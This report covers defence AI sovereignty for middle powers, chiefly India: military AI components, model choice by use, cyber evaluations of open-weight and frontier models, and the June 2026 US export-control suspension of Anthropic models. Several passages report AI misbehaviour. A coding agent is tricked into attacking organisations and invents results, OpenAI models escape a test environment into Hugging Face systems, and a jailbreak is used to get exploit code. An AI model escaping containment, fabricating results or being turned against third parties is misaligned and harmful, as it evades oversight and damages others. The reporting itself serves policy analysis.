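# Defence AI Sovereignty for Middle Powers That Depend on Foreign Models and Chips

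## What a military AI system is made of and who controls each part

Defence AI sovereignty is the degree to which a state can run, change and keep using its military AI without another party's permission. This matters to most countries because firms in the United States and China make nearly all frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and American firms design most of the chips that run them. Defence ministries elsewhere must decide how much foreign supply they can accept, and in which systems.

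That decision became less theoretical in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce told the American developer Anthropic to obtain export licences before giving any foreign person its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody, and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the episode and calls the United States and China "producer states" and every other country, to varying degrees, a "dependent state".

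### An assistant at an Indian headquarters

The Indian Army's EKAM platform offers a chat assistant, a translator, a document generator and a summariser, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Indian Army showcases dual use AI technologies at India AI Summit* (2026). EKAM is air-gapped, meaning its machines have no connection to outside networks. A staff officer at a corps headquarters might load forty patrol reports into the summariser and ask for a one-page summary for the morning briefing.

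The software breaks the reports into fragments of words, turns the fragments into numbers and multiplies them by the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. The result is a prediction of the next fragment of the summary, and the software repeats the step until the page is complete. A developer creates the model through training, which involves running an enormous quantity of text through it and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the predictions improve. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, and it does not change the weights.

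Training and inference both need graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do very many multiplications at once, but training needs far more of them. SK Telecom of South Korea trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights, on between 1,024 and 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips for about 73 days, according to the project's entry in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Inference mainly requires enough chips to hold the weights in memory. The Indian model Sarvam 105B has 105 billion weights, which fill 210 gigabytes at two bytes each. One H200 holds 140 gigabytes, so two can hold the model with some room left for the patrol reports. A headquarters with hundreds of users would need more chips. Still, this difference is why a country that cannot train a leading model can often run one.

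Running a model also requires its weights. Developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download. Developers of closed models keep them private and usually sell access through an application programming interface (API), where the customer sends text over a network and the model runs on the provider's machines. Some also sell controlled installations on the customer's premises. An air gap rules out API access because the reports can't be sent to the provider. The Army built EKAM to host open-source and Indian models, as defence minister Rajnath Singh explained in *Sashakt, Surakshit and Viksit Bharat goal aimed at building a nation*.

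The next component is military data. A model trained on public text will handle the Army's abbreviations, unit names and report formats poorly. The Army can teach it these by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Or it can leave the weights unchanged and have software find relevant documents and pass them to the model with the officer's request. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and EKAM includes it. The Army is tailoring the platform to its doctrine and to classified data, according to The Tribune's *Army embraces AI revolution, launches Boots to Bytes plan*, and the project's second phase is the Army's own large language model.

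The remaining parts, which attract less attention, are a building with electricity and cooling, the software that connects the model, documents and users, and people who can keep it all working. The Army asked industry for the system's services and hardware together, through the Defence Ministry's innovation scheme iDEX, under the title *AI as a Service along with Infra Setup*. The people are still needed long after delivery. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that a model can start under national control and later pick up foreign dependencies through updates and links to outside services. They judge that India lacks a coordinated way of managing this.

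### Who controls each part

The United States and China have 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and deploying frontier AI, and their companies made virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the two countries. The computing figure is based on June 2025 data about where the machines are located. The American share would be larger if the chips were counted by who designed them, because American firms design most of the advanced ones and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, as Singh and Sengupta note. The model ranking comes from LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. Those votes are only a loose guide to how well a model would summarise patrol reports, though few would expect a military test to change which countries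 lead.

Nvidia alone supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the index. In India, American firms had supplied all 38,000 GPUs in the public computing pool by early 2026 (Joshi, 2026, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*).

When CNAS first published the index in April 2026, 31 per cent of its projects disclosed no foreign partner. By the August update, that share had risen to 37 per cent. American companies take part in four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner, or about half of all projects.

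The CNAS *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts as a partner any organisation whose technology is a critical dependency, including the maker of the chips and the creator of a model that others adapt. A ministry whose only foreign supplier is Nvidia has a foreign partner under this rule. Yet the entry for A.X K1 names only Korean partners, although SK Telecom trained the model on Nvidia chips. Some of the 37 per cent probably depend on American hardware as well. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any government computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

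A country has more choice at the model layer. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 used Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta. Other governments train from scratch, and such projects now make up about 40 per cent of all model projects, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A small model can still be good enough for a narrow job. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, and the fine-tuned version translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. The headquarters assistant's task is similar, although one canton's translation work is weak evidence of how well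 a small model would handle intelligence reports.

A defence ministry's strongest starting position is in data, because no foreign company has its patrol reports. Storing those reports inside the country gives the ministry only part of the control it needs. Singh and Sengupta distinguish data localisation, a rule that data must stay on servers inside the country, from data sovereignty, which also covers who runs the servers and the software on them. An Indian agency that stores its files in a Mumbai data centre run by an American cloud company has data localisation but not data sovereignty.

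### How much control counts as sovereignty

A state's control over each of these parts can be partial. The Army can own its chips and keep them in its own building, yet have no means of replacing them. If Washington stopped exports, the existing chips would keep producing summaries for years, but the Army could not expand. An open-weight model on the Army's own disks would also keep working, while API access could end the same day. Mulani (2026), in *Visions of Sovereign AI*, therefore assesses countries on two separate scales, autonomy (control over AI capabilities) and resilience (the ability to sustain them).

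*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a nation's sovereignty with two scores from 0 to 1, the share of its computing power that is sovereign and the share of each generation's frontier models that is sovereign. India scores 0 on models because it has trained none at the frontier. Its computing score depends on what "sovereign" means for an imported chip. The Army's machines score 1 if ownership is enough, but close to 0 if India must also be able to make the chips. Clancy and Naugle lean towards the stricter reading. They compare AI with air power, where a state that buys fighters it cannot design or build stays reliant on its foreign supplier. India's air force is in this position with its Russian and French fighters.

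Singh and Sengupta treat the matter as a budgeting problem. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), computing (C), models (M) and norms (N), the last meaning how well AI reflects local languages and values, and add the scores up:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

The weights w sum to 1 and represent the government's priorities. Models have their own formula, M = 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C, capped at 1. Here x is spending on models, a is how productively the country spends it, and θ is how strongly data (D) and computing (C) reinforce each other. If either D or C is near zero, the last term is close to zero and M depends almost entirely on spending on models.

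They then ask how open to foreign technology a country should be, on a scale O from 0 to 1. Openness brings benefits that taper off, g·ln(1 + kO), and risks that grow steadily, pO. A government that puts weight α on sovereignty and is sensitive to risk by a factor λ should stop opening up where the next unit of benefit equals the next unit of risk, which works out to

O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

whenever the result lies between 0 and 1. A defence ministry has a higher α and λ than a health ministry, so it should choose less openness, and the two can both be right within one government. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the formula can order the choices without putting a number on any of them. For military use, the bigger trouble is the addition in S, which lets plentiful data make up for missing chips. A summariser with no chips to run on produces nothing, and for a single working system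 the weakest part is a better guide than the average.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a dependent state can realistically control inference, deployment, data and governance, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace because the cost of staying at the frontier at least doubles every year and may rise as much as 3.5-fold. CNAS similarly describes sovereignty for most economies as managing dependencies and choosing which layers matter most.

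### India as a middle power

A middle power is a state that has substantial military and industrial means but hosts no developer of the most capable AI models. Chatham House, the London policy institute, makes a similar distinction. Its comparison of countries, which uses the 2024 Global AI Index, lists the United States and China as "AI superpowers" and groups the others separately.

Whether India is a middle power is debatable. It has more than 1.4 billion people, nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest armies, and many Indians would find the label too modest. Its AI effort is also unusually broad. CNAS counts 11 government-backed projects there, more than in any other country, and lists India among the few places with working programmes in computing, models and data. But the index includes infrastructure projects from $2 million and model or data projects from $250,000, so a high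 count is weak evidence of strength. South Korea, with a small fraction of India's population, has trained a model with about five times as many weights as India's Sarvam 105B. Joshi treats India as a middle power, which is the better description of its position on models and chips. Suppliers have more reason to accommodate India than Portugal or Chile, so those countries may not be offered the terms India wins, and they will probably also be bound by any dependence India cannot escape.

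### The Indian bodies and the three choices

India's Ministry of Defence pays for the Army, Navy and Air Force and buys most of their equipment. Under the ministry, Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff (HQ IDS) coordinates the three services, and the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) designs weapons and electronics and licenses them to industry. In September 2026 the defence minister launched a framework for sharing software source code with those licensees (India Education Diary, *'VIMARSH' DRDO-Industry Synergy Meet*, 2026). Having the source code helps a company maintain the software in much the same way that having the weights helps a model's user.

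The Indian government launched the IndiaAI Mission, a civilian programme, in 2024 with about ₹10,000 crore (some $1.1 billion). It subsidises computing for start-ups, covering up to 25 per cent of their costs through grants and equity, according to the government's press office, PIB. Two model developers, BharatGen and Sarvam, appear repeatedly in Indian plans. BharatGen is a publicly funded research effort that presented a model with 17 billion parameters, or weights, for 22 Indian languages in February 2026, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026). Sarvam is a private company in Bengaluru that has government support and has become the armed forces' most prominent AI supplier.

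On 27 October 2026 Sarvam signed a memorandum of understanding with HQ IDS. The memorandum runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry* (2026), and sets a framework for projects across all three services, which Sarvam's defence division, Chanakya, will carry out. The focus areas include decision support, target acquisition and sensor data fusion, and humans are to oversee operational decisions, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026). All three services will have access to the same foundation models, the general models on which developers build particular applications. Sharing should save money and spread lessons between services, but a flaw in one model could affect all three.

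The government may soon push harder in the same direction by asking critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prioritise Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026). The ministry has three ways to supply a model for the officer with forty patrol reports. It can pay an Indian developer to train one from scratch, which provides the weights and the know-how but performance well below the frontier. It can fine-tune a foreign open-weight model on Indian data and run it on its own machines, though its foreign developer will have chosen what went into the original training. Or it can license a closed model, which offers the strongest performance but only for as long as the developer and the developer's government allow it.

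## Deciding which military uses need which kind of model

A defence ministry can use a national model for some tasks and an adapted foreign model or a licensed closed one for others. An officer summarising forty patrol reports and a team guarding the headquarters network have different needs, and a ministry that buys the same kind of model for both will probably overpay for the summaries or underprotect the network. A sensible first step is to list the uses and ask the same four questions about each.

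### Four questions

*How capable must the model be?* The ministry should look for the weakest model that does the job well enough, because the less capable the model it needs, the more suppliers it can choose from. To find that model, it has to test several on its own reports or images and have people who know the work mark the results, since public leaderboards can't settle the question.

*How secret is the data?* Secrecy determines where the model can run. If the data cannot leave the building, the military cannot use a model through an API.

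A ministry should ask how long each military use can go without its model. Its outage estimates should include the time needed to replace a model as well as to repair a server, since a supplier's withdrawal can last much longer than a technical fault.

The more harm a model could cause if it is wrong or has been tampered with, the more the ministry should spend on checks and human oversight. Ordinary mistakes occur at a steady rate, which testing can estimate. But someone who tampers with a model can make it fail only at a chosen moment, and ordinary tests may never trigger that failure.

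The need for capability favours closed American models, while other considerations usually favour models whose weights the ministry keeps on its own machines. The choice is easy when a model it can keep there is good enough for the job.

| | Summarising documents | Recognising targets on a drone with no network link | Defending military networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability needed** | Modest and fairly stable | Modest but specialised | Close to what attackers have, so it keeps rising |
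| **Secrecy of the data** | High | High for the training images; the enemy may also capture the drone with the model aboard | Very high: logs, network maps and source code would guide an intruder |
| **Tolerable downtime** | Days, because officers can read the reports themselves | None in flight, though no supplier can switch off a model that is already aboard | Minutes during an attack |
| **Harm from error or tampering** | A missed report misleads a commander; officers can check the originals | A strike on civilians or friendly troops, with little chance to check | An intruder goes unseen, or a tampered model with system access becomes the intruder |
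| **Model that fits** | A small or older language model on the ministry's machines | A small image model, trained on the right pictures | No single model fits |

### Summaries and drones

Models have been able to summarise ordinary prose adequately for several years. A better model would miss fewer things, but the officer can catch much of what a weaker one misses by opening the reports. Keeping the material secret matters more than the model's quality, and the ministry can do that by running a model the size of Sarvam 105B on a couple of chips.

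The drone is even less able to run a frontier model. Its camera might take 30 pictures a second, so the software has about 33 milliseconds to examine each one on a small chip that shares a battery with the motors. An image recogniser with ten million weights, at one byte each, takes up 10 megabytes of memory, while Sarvam 105B needs about 21,000 times as much. With no network link, the drone cannot use a larger model running elsewhere, so the ministry gains little here from access to the best models in the world.

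The drone is not necessarily the safer purchase, because even a tiny model can make fatal mistakes. The model's quality depends on whether its training pictures resemble what the camera will see, including vehicles under nets, in snow or beside civilian trucks. An older model design can still do the work, but the enemy will change its camouflage and decoys, and the ministry must have the weights and training pictures to retrain the model when that happens.

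### What India's forces want

The Indian forces' stated plans lean towards uses that small models can serve. Their agreement with Sarvam covers applications, research, knowledge management, training and decision support (Hindustan Times, *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities*, 2026). The services will also share systems for mapping and for interpreting sensor images, and Sarvam will apply models including its 105B model (IANS, *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects*, 2026). The Army's Central Command wants AI for logistics and is working with a transport university, Gati Shakti Vishwavidyalaya, and industry experts, including some from Microsoft (IANS, *Army Central Command Chief on Tech-Driven Warfare*, 2026).

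Knowledge management and training resemble the summariser. Target acquisition, which the agreement also names, resembles the drone. Logistics can require secrecy, because a forecast of where fuel and shells will be needed next month shows where the Army expects to fight. A foreign partner could help with routine transport planning, but the ministry would need to handle operational stocks separately.

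"Decision support" is too broad to classify. It could mean a summary of the morning's reports or a ranked list of targets, which differ greatly in the harm they could do. The ministry should apply the questions to each piece of software rather than to the heading in the agreement. The focus areas that IANS reports do not include network defence. Another body, such as the Defence Cyber Agency, may simply be responsible for it, but the omission leaves the most demanding use outside India's most prominent military AI agreement.

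Scarce data also favours small models. A firm building a target recogniser needs many labelled pictures of each vehicle, taken from above, in different weather and in infrared. The armed forces have few such pictures of foreign equipment and good reason to classify them, so an Indian start-up may have a few hundred where it would like many thousands. A large model can memorise a few hundred pictures and then fail on new ones. Developers therefore usually take a modest-sized model already trained on public images and fine-tune it, or only its last layers, on the military ones. Classified data also has to stay on military premises, so the chips there limit the size of the model a firm can train.

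Data scarcity is less of a problem for large language models, because fine-tuning or retrieval can adapt them with relatively little military data. It is therefore a stronger reason to use small models for work with sensors than for work with documents.

### How far open-weight models trail

Software for network defence has to keep up with attackers whose tools improve every few months, whereas patrol reports are about as hard to summarise this year as last. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the agent invented some results, so the operators had to check its claims. Even so, the attackers had access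 to a leading closed model through ordinary commercial accounts.

A defender that wants to run a model on its own machines has to settle for an open-weight one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the gap between one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and closed models. They published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested attack skills, which are easier to measure than defensive ones, but the two overlap a good deal because a defender must find a vulnerability before fixing it.

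One test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines that an attacker must cross in 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model began with a foothold in the network and could process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Kimi K3 made ten attempts:

| | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
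| Complete runs, out of 10 | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Flaws turned into full control of the software, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

The last row comes from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which models must write working attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to see their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

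With only ten runs, one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rate really is one in ten and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^22 is about 0.9). A weak model may therefore be dangerous when an attacker can run it repeatedly, whereas a defender has to succeed every time. The network was an easy target, though, with a path deliberately built through it, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

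The gap between open-weight and closed models can also be measured in months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published shortly before the Kimi K3 results, compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, trailed closed models by four months on the short tasks and nearly seven months on the networks. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also did not tune the open-weight models for best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

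Frontier models then improved again. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 had scored 32 per cent two months earlier. On 1 December the UK institute, AISI, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), on a much tougher simulated network. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices and planted no route for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

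GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its earlier networks.

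These runs also had their safeguards off. No security team was watching the simulation, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. In separate tests, the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also gives it 52 per cent on evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent, although the newer model is far better at breaking in. This is some comfort to defenders who watch their networks closely.

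AISI has not reported an open-weight result on Zero Energy. Kimi K3 would probably fail it, judging by its record on the easier network. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, one would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate of this lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps closed ones have made since April 2026, so the wait could be longer.

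### Whether a trailing model is good enough

Network defenders spend their days sorting through logs, writing rules that detect intrusions, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that a model trailing the frontier can do much of this work, and that the work gets steadily cheaper as the price of any fixed level of ability falls.

In a similar test on real systems, teams from nine British government organisations spent a month scanning the government's public code with frontier models. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each, and the organisations fixed all the critical ones. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* concludes that how teams organised the work mattered more than which model they used, and that many near-frontier and frontier models do comparably well at scanning code.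 One team, for instance, passed each finding through six stages that checked one another, and a person then verified what was left. The centre gives no figures for the model comparison, so this evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

Most attackers do not use frontier models. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 and attributes this largely to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold API access. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses. Defenders gain more against such attacks from patching quickly than from using a better model.

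Trailing models have also been used against leading ones in one case. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face fended them off with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models, according to The Decoder. However, no state backed the attack, and the OpenAI models were trying to complete a test, not to stay in the systems for months.

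Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". They worry about a lasting gap between the models attackers use and those defenders use, on top of the advantages attackers already have. The NCSC judges that keeping pace with frontier AI will almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience over the next decade. Speed of adoption matters as well as access, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to an NCSC official quoted in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

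In August, Woodward and Rogoyski considered the objection that AI's cyber abilities might level off and let a trailing model catch up, but they thought it unwise to plan on that. The Zero Energy results have since made the objection much weaker.

A model that trails the frontier is good enough for daily work and for defending against attackers who rely on old weaknesses. But a military network also faces foreign intelligence services, which will look for flaws that nobody has patched. If they have a frontier model and the defender's model is six months behind, they can search for those flaws first. The harm depends on how many such flaws remain, which nobody knows in advance.

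The ministry can reduce the problem by splitting network defence into separate uses and choosing a model for each. Monitoring relies on logs and network maps, which are secret and arrive continuously, so it suits an open-weight model on the ministry's own machines, provided the ministry has the large cluster that a model like Kimi K3 requires. Searching for new flaws needs the strongest model available. Much military software is built from public components, and the ministry could send their code to a closed model abroad, as the British teams did, although the provider would learn something about the ministry's systems from its choice of components. If access stopped, the search would slow down but the monitoring would continue. The ministry's own code remains difficult to search because it is too secret to send abroad, and Kimi K3 may be weaker than the model an attacker has.

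## How access to a foreign model can be cut off

A ministry that uses a closed American model to search its software for unpatched flaws can lose that model overnight. This happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026, when the US government first used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market. A company can also cut off a customer on its own initiative, as Microsoft did to an Indian oil refiner in 2025. Chinese developers could stop publishing the open-weight models that many countries rely on, though customers would then have much longer to react.

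### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers checked its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

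Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5 by wording requests to get around its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of Amazon's report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

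The order applied by nationality rather than location, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. It covered a Canadian on a work visa in Texas, and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not an American in Delhi. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off the same day and asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", as LBC reported. Anthropic's older models kept working, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

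Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it lost access to them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The shutdown was still a mild test of dependence, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few customers can have built anything important on it, and most could go back to the model they had used the week before. A similar order against a model that a military had used for a year would do far more damage.

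Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of named organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

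Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The company promised the government early access to future models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Foreign partners waited longest for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government over access for the rest of Project Glasswing, including its international members.

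### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check their products against it. It can act faster by confidentially telling one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular transaction now needs a licence, effective immediately. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

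Few people have to agree before a letter goes out. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not needed an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, and one of them might have raised the effect on allies had they reviewed the letter.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22 of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither fits the order well. Britain, Canada and India are not on the military-intelligence list, yet the order covered their citizens. Mayer Brown's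 *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of these grounds against every foreign person unprecedented. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that goes with interim controls.

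The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States legally counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer on a work visa opened a file of controlled model weights in San Francisco, that would count as an export to India.

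Lawyers doubt that the same reasoning applies to someone who types a question and reads the answer, because that user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a "release", and that potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

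Commerce has two possible replies. One concerns distillation, which means sending a model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, access starts to resemble a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet giving a foreigner that version is not a deemed export.

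Rozenshtein raises the other reply, that some of the models' answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. However, Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items they helped anyone to make.

The doubters have the better argument about remote access, but it shouldn't reassure a foreign ministry much, because Congress could finish passing the bill or BIS could formally control models of a certain ability. The doubts largely disappear when a developer installs a closed model on a customer's premises abroad, since the weights then physically leave the United States. This protects a ministry from sudden disconnection, but it is also the arrangement that Washington has the clearest legal power to forbid in advance.

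Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada and lost access to Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. This argument is hard to win, but few others are available because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual statute for challenging agency actions.

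A week later the government withdrew the order, giving Legion what it had sued for. American courts usually dismiss such a case as moot unless the plaintiff can show that the government is likely to act the same way again. The court does not appear to have ruled in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, so the legality of the June order remains unsettled.

### The case for the order

Commerce had reason to worry. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the general public. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, whose account of the government's position Rozenshtein summarises, a trusted partner showed officials a jailbreak that gave "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem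 or withdraw the model, the company refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

Kessler also denied that the decision rested on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, and said it came from the government's own assessment of the risk. State-backed hackers had already used Anthropic's models through ordinary commercial accounts in 2025. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the risk of foreign military-intelligence use has a factual basis.

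Distillation strengthens the case for cutting off access quickly. A foreign laboratory can use a model's answers to copy its abilities without its safeguards, and it keeps the copy after losing access. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek, among others, of systematically extracting abilities from its models.

The evidence about this particular jailbreak is much weaker. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried reproduced the single exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which no American order could have removed. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it also reports that Commerce's own AI testing centre, CAISI, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The jailbreak was probably minor and the worldwide order disproportionate, although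 officials who had a report of working exploit code could not have been sure of that on 12 June.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to allow some military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Nothing an Indian or British agency did in June could have prevented the cut-off. A foreign customer therefore has to consider its supplier's relations with Washington as well as its own government's.

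### Who receives new models

The government continued to influence access to new models after it lifted the order. At its request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June and shared their names with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Later that month CNBC reported that officials had begun to decide which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

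The formal basis is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Under its voluntary arrangement, a developer may give the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order does not require licences, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow this route. After the Anthropic letter, a developer would be unwise to treat the arrangement as optional.

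Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it was to exempt lower-cost open models. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read it by September, but most open-source developers had not. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions*, published in October by the legal publication Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

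An allied defence ministry most needs to know whether foreign governments can ever become trusted partners or will always have to wait for general release. A delay of a few weeks matters most for finding software flaws, because organisations with early access can search for them first.

Conner is a committed critic who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, in which he accuses the president of taking control of model releases without authority from Congress. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-wing think tank, had already described the executive order as a licensing system in all but name in *What Should Be Done* (2026). On a milder reading, a short delay for safety testing is reasonable for powerful models, and GPT-5.6's 12 days of restricted access support this view.

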